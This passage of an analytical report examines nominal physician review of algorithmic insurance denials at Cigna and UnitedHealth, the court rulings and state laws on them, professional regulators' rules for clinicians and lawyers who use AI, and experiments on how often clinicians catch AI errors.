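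Cigna says that PxDx is not prior authorisation, in which a patient needs the insurer's approval before treatment. The patient has already had the test, so the denial affects only who pays. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* makes the same point about van Terheyden, whose doctor had the result and treated him. Cigna adds that doctors in its network should not pass the cost on to the patient. Van Terheyden did get a bill, though, and a patient who has paid $350 for one test may hesitate to have another.

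Muney told ProPublica that PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". But Cigna's lawyers wrote in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. The lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another.

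Such claims may not need a doctor. Muney said that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors, and patients pay for those salaries through their premiums. An insurer could state in its policies that it covers vitamin D tests only for certain diagnoses, and let a computer apply the rule. Patients would then know that a computer had refused their claim. Cigna's letters instead included a doctor's name and a medical conclusion. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

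### What a court has decided so far

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They said its policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that medical directors did decide, with the help of PxDx. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account is true and decides whether it would amount to a breach of the law.

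In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's argument and held that the company could not interpret its policies to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also thought a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. The order is the clearest judicial statement so far that a nominal review does not count, but it rests on facts the plaintiffs still have to prove.

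Drozd did look at evidence on one question, whether PxDx had handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, and he agreed with Cigna that it had not. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a distinctive letter, and that these three, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, had never received one. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. Drozd also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits, because none had identified a term in their plan that entitled them to the money.

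The remaining claims are that Cigna breached its duty to the members of employers' health plans and broke California's unfair competition law. According to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026. Plaintiffs in a similar case in Connecticut are sharing its witnesses. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the California plaintiffs asked on 30 October to represent three million people. No court has yet found PxDx unlawful or established how long the doctors spent on each denial.

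### UnitedHealth and the length-of-stay estimate

UnitedHealth, the largest insurer in Medicare Advantage (the private version of Medicare), faces a lawsuit over a program called nH Predict. The program compares a patient with about six million earlier patients to estimate how many days of care she will need after leaving hospital. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the program to deny care that their policies covered.

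Gene Lokken, 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes internal documents that set a target for 2023. Staff had to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the program's estimate (less than five hours for a 20-day estimate) or risk discipline.

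If this is true, the staff had nearly the opposite problem to the one at Cigna. They could examine the patient's circumstances for as long as they liked but had almost no freedom to act on what they found, so longer reviews would not help them.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It told Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*) that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. UnitedHealth Group accepts in its *Defendants' Response to Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) that care coordinators use the tool, so the dispute is about how closely they had to follow it.

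In 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. In March 2026 a magistrate judge at least partly granted the families' document requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. That August, the families were still opposing a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Here too, no court has decided whether the central allegation is true.

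Many news stories repeat the plaintiffs' claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that patients won, but the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

### Whether signing a denial is practising medicine

The California plaintiffs are suing Cigna, not its medical directors, and ProPublica did not report disciplinary action against any of the doctors it named. This may seem surprising after the cases of Bawa-Garba and Vaught, because Cigna's doctors were not handling an emergency and could have opened a patient's file. But they did not design PxDx, and their employer was counting how many cases they cleared.

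A state medical board could in principle investigate these doctors, but it would first have to decide whether denying payment for a treatment counts as practising medicine. The American Medical Association's policy is that it does when a doctor denies payment because the treatment isn't medically necessary. Insurers prefer to call this a decision about benefits, because the patient can still have the treatment and pay for it themselves.

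Courts have found some truth in both views. In *Corcoran v. United HealthCare* (1992), a federal appeals court accepted that an insurer's reviewers made medical decisions, but only as part of deciding what the plan would cover. Federal law on employee benefits therefore barred a couple's claim over the death of their unborn child. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), the medical director of an Arizona insurer refused to approve gallbladder surgery. The state medical board sent him a letter of concern, and he argued it had no authority over him. The Arizona Court of Appeals ruled that it did, because he had made a medical decision even though he was not treating the patient.

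Under *Murphy*, if a Cigna medical director told a board that she had only confirmed a mismatch between two codes, she might escape its authority, but Cigna would then have trouble showing that a doctor had made the decision. If she said she had used her medical judgement, the board could ask how she had done so in about a second.

Murphy received only a letter, and even boards that have authority have practical reasons not to use it. Boards mostly act on complaints, and a patient with an unpaid bill is more likely to complain to the insurance regulator, if she complains at all. The medical director may be licensed in a different state. Each denial may cost a patient only a few hundred dollars, which looks minor compared with a death or a sexual assault.

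Insurance regulators are the more natural authority, but they supervise the company rather than its doctors. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported that California's insurance department was coordinating an investigation of Cigna with other states. Maryland's regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it hard to meet the state's requirement that reviews be objective and flexible.

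### Laws that require a doctor to decide

California law already barred anyone other than a competent, licensed health professional from issuing denials. In 2024 the state passed SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which specifies what that professional has to consider. Other states followed with narrower or stricter rules. The last column below applies each rule to PxDx as the former employees describe it.

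| Rule | What it requires | Would a one-second signature do? |
|---|---|---|
| California's earlier law | A competent licensed professional makes the denial | No, in Drozd's view, if the plaintiffs' account is true |
| California SB 1120, from January 2025 | The professional considers the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances; software may not deny care | Almost certainly not |
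| Texas SB 815, from September 2025 | An automated system may not make a denial, even partly | Probably not, but "partly" leaves room for argument |
| Nebraska LB 77, from January 2026 | An AI-based algorithm may not be the sole basis for a denial | Possibly, if code matching does not count as AI |
| Arizona HB 2175, from July 2026 | A medical director reviews each denial individually and uses independent medical judgement | No, least of all in batches |
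| Medicare's WISeR model, from January 2026 | A licensed clinician makes the final decision to refuse | Unclear |

The definitions matter because Cigna says that PxDx involves no algorithms, AI or machine learning, so Nebraska's law might not cover it. That claim would not exempt PxDx from California's SB 1120, which also covers any "other software tool", because Cigna itself describes PxDx as software that matches codes. SB 1120 also covers reviews that take place after treatment, so Cigna's point about prior authorisation would not exempt it either. Arizona's law regulates the doctor's review whatever software is used.

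SB 1120 requires the reviewer to consider the patient's clinical history "as applicable", so an insurer could argue that for a vitamin D test, the diagnosis code is all the history that applies. The law also sets no minimum review time and does not require the reviewer to open the file. A regulator may inspect how the insurer uses its software but has to decide what counts as considering a patient's history.

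State laws also leave many patients unprotected. Drozd held that California could enforce its earlier law against insurers despite the federal law on employee benefits, because the state was regulating insurance. But states generally cannot apply their insurance laws to employers that pay claims from their own funds and hire a company such as Cigna to process them. These plans cover most Americans who get health insurance through work.

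In 2024 Medicare told Medicare Advantage insurers that an algorithm could assist a coverage decision, but that the decision had to be based on the individual patient's circumstances. If the allegations about the 1 per cent target are true, UnitedHealth's practice would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required prior authorisation. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model is a six-year trial of prior authorisation in six states for a short list of services, including some nerve stimulators, skin substitutes and knee operations. Technology companies screen the requests with AI and other tools. They may approve a request automatically, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one. Medicare pays the companies a share of the money their reviews save, adjusted for their performance.

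This requirement covers who must decide but not much about how, so a clinician who approved the software's refusals in batches might formally meet it. The payment also gives the company a reason to refuse more and to spend less on each review, much like the sums behind Cigna's nerve test. The harm could be greater than at Cigna because a WISeR refusal can come before the patient has had the treatment. But the patient's doctor can resubmit a request any number of times, and Medicare can audit the companies' decisions.

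### How to recognise a nominal review

The time a doctor spends on a claim is the easiest part of a review to measure. An average of 1.2 seconds is too short to read a claim, let alone a medical record, so it is good evidence that most claims got no real review. Longer times are much weaker evidence that a review took place. If regulators required two minutes per claim, a doctor could leave each file open that long without reading it.

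A count of opened files is harder to dispute, since a log can record that a doctor signed fifty denials without opening any. But a doctor may open a file without reading it, and reading it does not guarantee a better decision. The doctor who reviewed Van Terheyden's first appeal cited his records and still upheld the denial.

In June 2026 the inspector general of the federal health department reported on Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities. NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, refused 14 per cent of requests, and insurers reversed 97 per cent of its refusals that patients appealed, according to EIN Presswire's *HHS OIG reports highlight MA insurer denials*. These figures cover admissions, whereas the lawsuit concerns how long patients could stay, so they don't show how nH Predict performed.

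Across all the insurers, 95 per cent of appealed refusals were reversed, but patients appealed only 18 per cent of refusals (HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Federal Fraud Watchdog Documents How Medicare Advantage Fails People*). So the insurers reversed about 17 per cent of all their refusals, and nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong. Even less is known about PxDx refusals, because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. The widely quoted figure that Cigna lost 80 per cent of appeals is for prior authorisations, not PxDx. The chair of a congressional committee cited it in a letter that ProPublica quotes, and asked whether PxDx might be similar.

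A reversal rate also depends on who hears the appeal. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) reports that insurers reversed only 36 per cent of appealed refusals for long-term care hospitals. Their first decisions may have been better in those cases, or their appeal reviewers may have been stricter. Appeals can also benefit from hindsight. RACmonitor complained that van Terheyden's outside reviewer justified the test by its result, which nobody had when his doctor ordered it.

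The inspector general acknowledged that it could not tell from the data which refusals were appropriate, and plans to examine a sample of case files, according to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*. A random sample would include patients who never appealed, and it need not be large. If independent doctors re-examined a random 400 of Cigna's 300,000 denials and found 10 per cent of them wrong, the error rate among all the denials would probably be between 7 and 13 per cent. At ten minutes per case, the review would take about 67 hours, which is less time than Cigna's doctors reportedly spent signing all 300,000 denials.

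That would measure how accurate the denials were, but not what the doctors contributed. If Cigna's list of codes is good, most denials could be correct even though nobody reviewed them. To measure the doctors' contribution, a regulator would need to know how often they refuse to sign, and whether they refuse in the right cases. The regulator could add fake claims that plainly deserve payment and count how many the doctors catch, much as researchers do in experiments on error detection. The doctors would need time to catch them, and when a claim is for a medical test that costs a few hundred dollars, an insurer might find it cheaper to pay the claim than to have a doctor review it.

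## What professional regulators require of users of AI, and how a tribunal applied it

State medical boards have clear authority over doctors who treat patients, though they may struggle to regulate doctors who work for insurers. Since 2024, regulators in several countries have set out what they expect when a doctor uses AI. They agree that she remains responsible for her decisions, but differ on how much she must know about the tool and how thoroughly she must check it. They give little guidance on outputs she cannot check.

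### The American federation's policy

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the American medical boards but does not license or discipline doctors itself, so its policies are only advice. In April 2024, delegates from the boards adopted the FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). Because boards regulate doctors and not technology, the policy treats a doctor who uses AI as "ultimately responsible" for that use and recommends that boards hold her accountable for any harm that occurs.

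Read literally, this would make her answer for every bad outcome, including those no competent doctor could have prevented. Most of the policy is less strict, because it holds her to the standard of care in how she responds to the AI.

The policy includes a chart in which the risk to patients rises as a tool's work comes closer to the practice of medicine, and it recommends that a board's scrutiny increase with that risk. A program that books appointments would presumably get little attention, while Dr A's prescribing software, which proposed a dose of a dangerous drug, would get a great deal. But a tool's function is only a rough guide to the harm it can do. A booking program that puts an urgent cancer referral at the back of the queue could do more harm than a diagnostic tool that a doctor consults about a mild rash.

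The policy also covers AI scribes, which write up consultations for doctors. The doctor must review the notes and will probably be accountable if an inaccurate one leads to harm. Poor record keeping was the basis for 6 per cent of boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019.

### Reasons for following advice and for rejecting it

Under the FSMB's policy, a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to explain why. If she simply carries it out, she may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome". In theory, a board could therefore discipline a doctor for accepting good advice without thinking, but it would rarely hear of such a case because patients who do well seldom complain.

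A doctor who rejects an AI recommendation should write down her reason and be ready to defend it if the patient does badly. The policy says the reason should generally be that following the advice would not have upheld the standard of care. This test is demanding because two treatments are often both acceptable, and a doctor may choose one because the patient fears the side effects of the other. On a strict reading, she would have to show that the AI's choice fell below the standard of care, not just that it was worse for this patient, though the word "generally" allows some exceptions.

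She needs a reason in both cases, but the policy's explicit instruction to document it applies only when she departs from the advice. On a busy shift, that makes agreeing with the software slightly easier than disagreeing, which could reinforce automation bias.

The doctor also may not ignore the tool's result, and the patient's records must show how she used it. The policy describes a doctor who "chooses" to use AI, but some scores, such as NarxCare's, can appear on the screen without her asking for them, and she would then have to respond to them.

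"Black box" algorithms are too complex for people to understand, but the FSMB does not want boards to prohibit them, because they may benefit patients greatly. It accepts that a doctor may be unable to explain step by step how such a tool reached its recommendation, but it expects her to offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how it did so and to explain why following or ignoring the output met the standard of care.

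A doctor can meet the second requirement by talking about her patient, but the first is much harder to meet honestly. Suppose a model flags possible sepsis in a patient with a normal temperature and blood pressure. The doctor might plausibly tell a board that the patient's fast pulse had probably triggered the warning. But the trigger may have been something else, such as the hour at which a nurse ordered a blood test, and neither she nor the board could find out. A board would learn more by asking what she saw when she examined the patient and whether it fitted the warning.

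### How other regulators differ

The New Mexico Medical Board has turned similar principles into a policy for its own licensees. Its *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Medical Practice* (2024, revised August 2025) warns that failing to "properly understand or oversee" AI could amount to unprofessional conduct. The possible penalties range from a letter of concern to the loss of a licence.

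The policy also restricts which tools doctors may use. A tool must meet at least one of three conditions: it has authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration, it supports a practitioner without diagnosing or treating independently, or its purpose, limitations, sources of training data and known biases are disclosed. A doctor could therefore use a support tool with an undisclosed formula and later face discipline for failing to understand it.

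The Medical Council of Ireland published its position on doctors' use of AI in October 2025. According to The Irish Times' *AI use by doctors brings ‘significant’ challenges, says Medical Council* (2025), doctors "must have confidence in the standard of the tool they are utilising". A law firm's summary on Mondaq adds that the doctor's own reasoning and judgement should be the final authority.

In Australia, *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*, from Ahpra, the national agency that registers health practitioners, explains how their existing codes of conduct apply to AI. It covers nurses as well as doctors, and the Nursing and Midwifery Board of Australia's *Applying your code of conduct to evolving technologies* (2024) refers nurses and midwives to it. A separate government guide tells clinicians to keep watching what a tool does, because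 software updates can gradually extend its functions, as another law firm notes on Mondaq. A ward nurse who has no say over updates, and may not hear about them, would find this hard.

The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) is more specific about checking. The table compares the five sets of expectations.

| Regulator | What the clinician should know about the tool | What she should do with its output | What she should tell the patient |
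|---|---|---|---|
| FSMB, US | Its design, training data and outputs | Apply her own judgement, have a reason for following it, and record her reason for departing from it | When and how she uses AI |
| New Mexico Medical Board | The basics of AI, and the tool's limitations and biases | Use it to support her reasoning, not replace it | That she uses AI, what it does, its limits, and that she makes the final decision |
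| Medical Council of Ireland | How it works and when it is appropriate | Assess it critically | As much as the use of AI in the patient's care warrants |
| Ahpra, Australia | Its training, intended use and limitations | Apply human judgement | That she uses AI, with consent if the tool needs personal data |
| Medical Council of New Zealand | What it is for, and its main capabilities and limitations | Check its accuracy "as far as is reasonably practicable", and record her reason for a departure with significant implications | A simple statement for low-risk AI, and explicit notice of high-risk AI that influences decisions |

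New Zealand's wording is the easiest to apply fairly, because it does not require checks that a doctor could not reasonably make. The guidance also says that she need not be an expert in AI. If her employer or professional body has not approved a tool, she must take reasonable steps to satisfy herself that it is safe, which implies that she may give their approval some weight. This would help Dr A, because her hospital supplied the software. She would still have to explain why she did not look at the evening's blood result, which she could have opened with one click.

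### What American boards have done since

It is unclear how boards have applied these expectations to individual doctors. A complaint about a wrong dose or a missed diagnosis may not mention software, particularly if the patient did not know the doctor had used any. At a conference in August 2026, a lawyer giving personal views asked regulators whether they would recognise an AI-related complaint if one arrived the next day. The lawyer's slides, *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, cite a review of 63 medical boards' public minutes, which found that 24 had put AI on their agenda since 2023. According to the slides, most boards have not moved beyond awareness.

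The lawyer divides AI tools into three kinds. Administrative tools raise few new problems for a board. With decision support, a licensed person makes the decision and remains responsible for it, so the board can review her judgement as it always has. The third kind acts without a person reviewing each step, and in the lawyer's view the usual analysis starts to work less well for these tools. The board can discipline a clinician who lets such a tool act within her practice, but whether it has any authority over the tool itself depends on the state's law.

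The FSMB has asked a new workgroup to deal with this gap. *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026), published in May, says the group will concentrate on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. It will review the 2024 policy, safety evidence, services sold directly to patients, and state schemes that let companies try out AI under relaxed rules. (Utah's medical licensing board has already asked the state to suspend one such trial.) The workgroup will then draft recommendations or model guidelines for boards. *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* lists a symposium in autumn 2026 and a report to the FSMB's delegates in April 2027, so boards will probably rely on the 2024 policy until then.

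### Lawyers who cited cases that did not exist

Courts and regulators have already judged lawyers for relying on AI. Chatbots can produce fake judgments or false quotations from real ones, and some lawyers have submitted these to courts. The leading English decision is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey and Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), which dealt with two such cases together.

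In the first case, Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister acting for a man who needed housing, cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI to prepare the document. The court thought that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it, but it did not decide which. In the second, a solicitor in an £89.4 million claim relied on legal research that his client had done with AI tools. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One fake decision was attributed to the judge who was dealing with the application.

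The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. It saw this as no different from the responsibility of a lawyer who relies on a trainee's work or an internet search. The duty also applies to a lawyer who uses research that somebody else did with AI. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators, along with the solicitor who had instructed Forey.

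One reason the court gave for not starting contempt proceedings against Forey was that such proceedings could not address possible failings by those who had trained and supervised her. It asked her regulator to look into her supervision. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, because published guidance had not been enough.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, received 42 reports of potential AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026). The SRA's notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), states that relying on AI output would not be a suitable defence for a lawyer who puts false citations before a court. Supervisors may also be in breach if they fail to review such work properly, and firms must have systems to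 manage the risks. The SRA can enforce the requirement on firms because it regulates them as well as individual solicitors, whereas medical boards have no comparable power over the hospitals that choose a doctor's software.

### The *Kumar* decision

Eight days after the warning notice, the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal gave its first decision on a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings, *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026). Kumar was a foreign lawyer registered to work in England. In 2024 he was convicted of knowingly employing someone who had no right to work in the country, and the SRA brought disciplinary proceedings over the conviction.

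Kumar represented himself and used AI to write his defence, which he filed on 12 March 2026. It cited four real cases, two with wrong references and two for points they did not support. On 8 April the SRA told him about the errors and drew his attention to *Ayinde*. He replied the next day with an apology and some corrections, but he had also used AI to write the reply, which contained more false material. For example, he appeared to quote the word "prosecutor" from a judgment that does not contain it. On 13 April he admitted this and said he lacked the expertise to verify the AI's output.

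Nobody accused Kumar of dishonesty. He described his conduct as "technological negligence" and blamed stress, poor mental health and his time away from legal practice. The tribunal found his medical evidence insufficient and was unmoved by his claim that he had not known about the warnings. It held that a lawyer is always responsible for the accuracy of his output. It did not matter that AI had produced the errors, because the same problem could arise with a search engine or the work of someone else for whom the lawyer was responsible.

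The tribunal struck him off, and said it would have done so for either the conviction or the misuse of AI alone. It gave "very substantial weight" to the fact that he had repeated his mistakes after the SRA had explained them. It accepted that not every mistake is serious enough for a tribunal, and did not treat typographical errors in his references as misconduct.

These facts are unusual, and the tribunal stressed that other panels would have to decide each case on its own facts. A lawyer who submitted one false citation and corrected it the same day might well keep his licence. The decision has no authority over doctors, but medical tribunals also ask whether a professional has understood what went wrong. Kumar sent his regulator a second set of errors, whereas Bawa-Garba kept her place on the register partly because she had corrected her failings.

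### Outputs that a professional can check, and outputs that she cannot

Kumar's claim that he lacked the expertise to verify the AI's work was weak, because he only had to find four judgments and read them. Anyone can search for English judgments online for free. The search takes minutes, requires no knowledge of how the chatbot works, and is usually enough to check what it wrote. Only some AI outputs in medicine are almost as easy to check.

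| Output | What the professional can compare it with | Can she check it before she acts? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citation | The published judgment | Yes, within minutes |
| Drug dose from a known formula | The formula and the latest test results | Yes, if she can see which results the software used |
| Note by an AI scribe | Her memory of the consultation, or a recording | Yes, if she does it soon |
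| Summary of a long medical record | The record | Yes, but it may take as long as doing without the summary |
| Finding on a scan | Her own reading or a colleague's | Partly, because experts can disagree |
| Risk score | What later happens to many similar patients | No, although she can check some of the inputs |

Risk scores are at the bottom because one patient's outcome can't prove a probability wrong. If a model gives a patient a 20 per cent chance of deteriorating and she recovers, the model may still have been right, since a 20 per cent risk means that about four out of five such patients will recover.

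A doctor's experience with the tool is a limited check on its accuracy. Suppose the model gives these patients a 20 per cent risk of deterioration when their true risk is 10 per cent. If a doctor treats ten of them, the model predicts that two will deteriorate. Two or more would do so about a quarter of the time, and the prediction would then look accurate or even too low. Among 1,000 patients, about 100 would deteriorate instead of the predicted 200, and the error would be obvious. The hospital or the developer can collect that many results, but a single doctor usually can't.

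The rule in *Ayinde* therefore applies well to the upper rows of the table. Dr A's dose belongs there because she had access to an authoritative source, the evening's kidney result. But Kumar had received an explicit warning before he repeated his errors, whereas nobody had told Dr A that the software might use an old result. A second overdose after such a warning would make her case much more like his. Experiments have found that clinicians often miss errors even when a check is available.

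A risk score has no equivalent of the published judgment to check it against. A closer comparison is a hospital laboratory result. A doctor who receives a potassium result does not repeat the test herself. She relies on the laboratory's quality controls and questions the number if it does not fit the patient. A regulator could treat a risk score in the same way and ask whether anyone had tested the model on similar patients, whether the doctor knew its main weaknesses, and whether she missed a sign that the score was wrong in this case.

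*Kumar* offers some support for this approach. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal faulted Kumar separately for failing to ensure his work was accurate and for failing to satisfy himself that his tools were reliable. A doctor often cannot verify a risk score, but she can at least ask what evidence there is that the tool works.

A stricter regulator might say that doctors should not act on anything they cannot verify. That rule would protect patients from bad models, which matters because hospitals have tested many AI tools far less thoroughly than they test their laboratories. It would also deprive patients of models that predict better than their doctors. Doctors often cannot switch off a score that their hospital has built into the patient's record.

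So what a doctor can reasonably know about a risk score depends largely on what the hospital tells her. The FSMB recommends that whoever selects an AI tool should train doctors to use it, give them reports on its performance and review it regularly. It also wants developers to design tools that medical boards can audit. But the boards license only individuals, so they cannot make a hospital or a developer do any of this. The policy doesn't address whether a doctor who never received a performance report has an excuse for not knowing what it would have shown.

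## Experiments on whether clinicians catch the errors of AI

A regulator that tells doctors to check an AI system's recommendations assumes that doctors who check will find most of the mistakes. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians AI output with known errors and recording what they did. In two studies published in 2026, clinicians missed or followed many of the errors, even though the physicians in one study had taken a course on the weaknesses of AI. Clinicians did better in other experiments, and the differences between the experiments help explain when a review protects patients.

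### Trained physicians and deliberate errors

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan took part in a randomised trial, which *NEJM AI* published in April 2026. All had completed 20 hours of training on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The training covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate answers critically. The design and results below come from the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

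In the trial described in *Trust or Verify?*, a protocol by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, ordinary medical resources or both. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The protocol called for subtle but clinically significant errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify. Three doctors, who did not know which advice each participant had received, marked the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

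Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the flawed-advice group came with sound advice. If the physicians did as well on those cases as the comparison group did, they diagnosed only about 62 per cent of the cases with errors correctly. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the drop among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

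The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. In an earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with similar training had the same 75 minutes for up to six cases. Those with an LLM scored 71.4 per cent, compared with 42.6 per cent for those without. Doctors whose AI is wrong in half of all cases may therefore still do better than doctors who have no AI, though the two trials had different participants and perhaps different cases. A court or regulator would not see that benefit, because it would look at the one case in which the doctor followed bad advice and the patient came to harm.

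The study also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training affected automation bias. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, by Ashoo (2026), a doctor who writes a newsletter on medical AI, nevertheless says the researchers found that the training made no difference. The study does show that automation bias persisted after 20 hours of training.

### Hallucinations that junior clinicians missed

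The other study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, tested whether junior clinicians could spot hallucinations (false or invented statements) in medical information from GPT-4o. Ashoo reports that they detected 15.8 per cent of the hallucinations across a set of simulated consultations, and that 13 per cent of them detected none. The clinicians did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

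The result about stakes suggests that the threat of discipline may not make clinicians check more carefully. But the simulation put no real patients at risk, and junior clinicians may concentrate harder on a ward, though they may also be more tired and have less time there.

Senior clinicians might be better at catching AI's errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists more often agree with wrong AI output. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, found that more advanced training seemed strongly protective, but only 20 residents took part, and they read descriptions of scans instead of the images.

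GPT-4o is also an old model. Newer models may hallucinate less, but their remaining hallucinations could be harder to spot. The model's age matters less in the Pakistani trial, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

Low detection rates complicate the legal question of what a competent clinician would have done. If most competent colleagues would have missed an error, missing it is weak evidence of incompetence. But 15.8 per cent is an average, and it would not excuse a doctor who overlooked an obvious error. An expert witness could test this by showing the same screen to several doctors who do not know how the case ended. In Dr A's case, the test would show how many of them open the tab with the evening's kidney result.

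### How many errors get through

Suppose a hospital's AI tool produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 15.8 per cent of the errors. They catch about eight and let 42 through:

1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.158) ≈ 42

Both rates vary widely from task to task. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that a tool for primary care in Africa produced hallucinated content in 50 of 1,469 responses, or 3.4 per cent. In one, the tool treated an oxygen reading as abnormal although it was normal at Nairobi's altitude. Ashoo cites another study that found hallucination rates of 34 to 37 per cent in AI-generated medical assessments. The two studies probably counted different things as hallucinations.

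Reviewers can also do far better than 15.8 per cent. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, a reduction of about 88 per cent. A wrong word often looks odd, and the reviewer may be able to check what the speaker said. Omissions are harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong.

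The table gives the number of errors that get past the reviewers for each 1,000 outputs.

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Reviewers catch 15.8% | Reviewers catch 50% | Reviewers catch 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 34 | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| 50 | 42 | 25 | 6 |
| 350 | 295 | 175 | 42 |

If a developer improved the model so that it made 10 errors instead of 50, the number getting through would fall from 42 to 8, even with poor reviewers. To get the same result with the original model, the reviewers would have to catch about 83 per cent of its errors.

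The table uses a fixed detection rate, but the rate will probably fall as errors become rarer. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. People searching for something, such as a weapon in luggage, miss it more often when it seldom appears. A doctor who has found nothing wrong with the last 99 outputs has good reason to expect the next one to be right.

Checking also becomes a worse use of a clinician's time as errors become rarer. At two minutes per output, checking 1,000 outputs takes more than 33 hours. If she catches half of the errors, she finds one every 80 minutes when there are 50 errors, and one every 400 minutes when there are 10. She may reasonably decide that her other patients need that time more.

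When AI errors are rarer, a clinician's objections are less likely to be right. Suppose a clinician reviews 1,000 outputs, catches half of the errors and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the correct outputs. If there are 50 errors, she makes about 73 objections, and a third of them are right. If there are 10, she makes about 55 objections, and only one in 11 is right. After enough mistaken objections, she may stop objecting.

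In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations in the flawed-advice group contained errors, far more than a hospital would knowingly tolerate. Because errors are probably rarer on the ward, clinicians may catch a smaller share of them there than in such an experiment, at least when the errors are equally hard to spot.

### Whether explanations help

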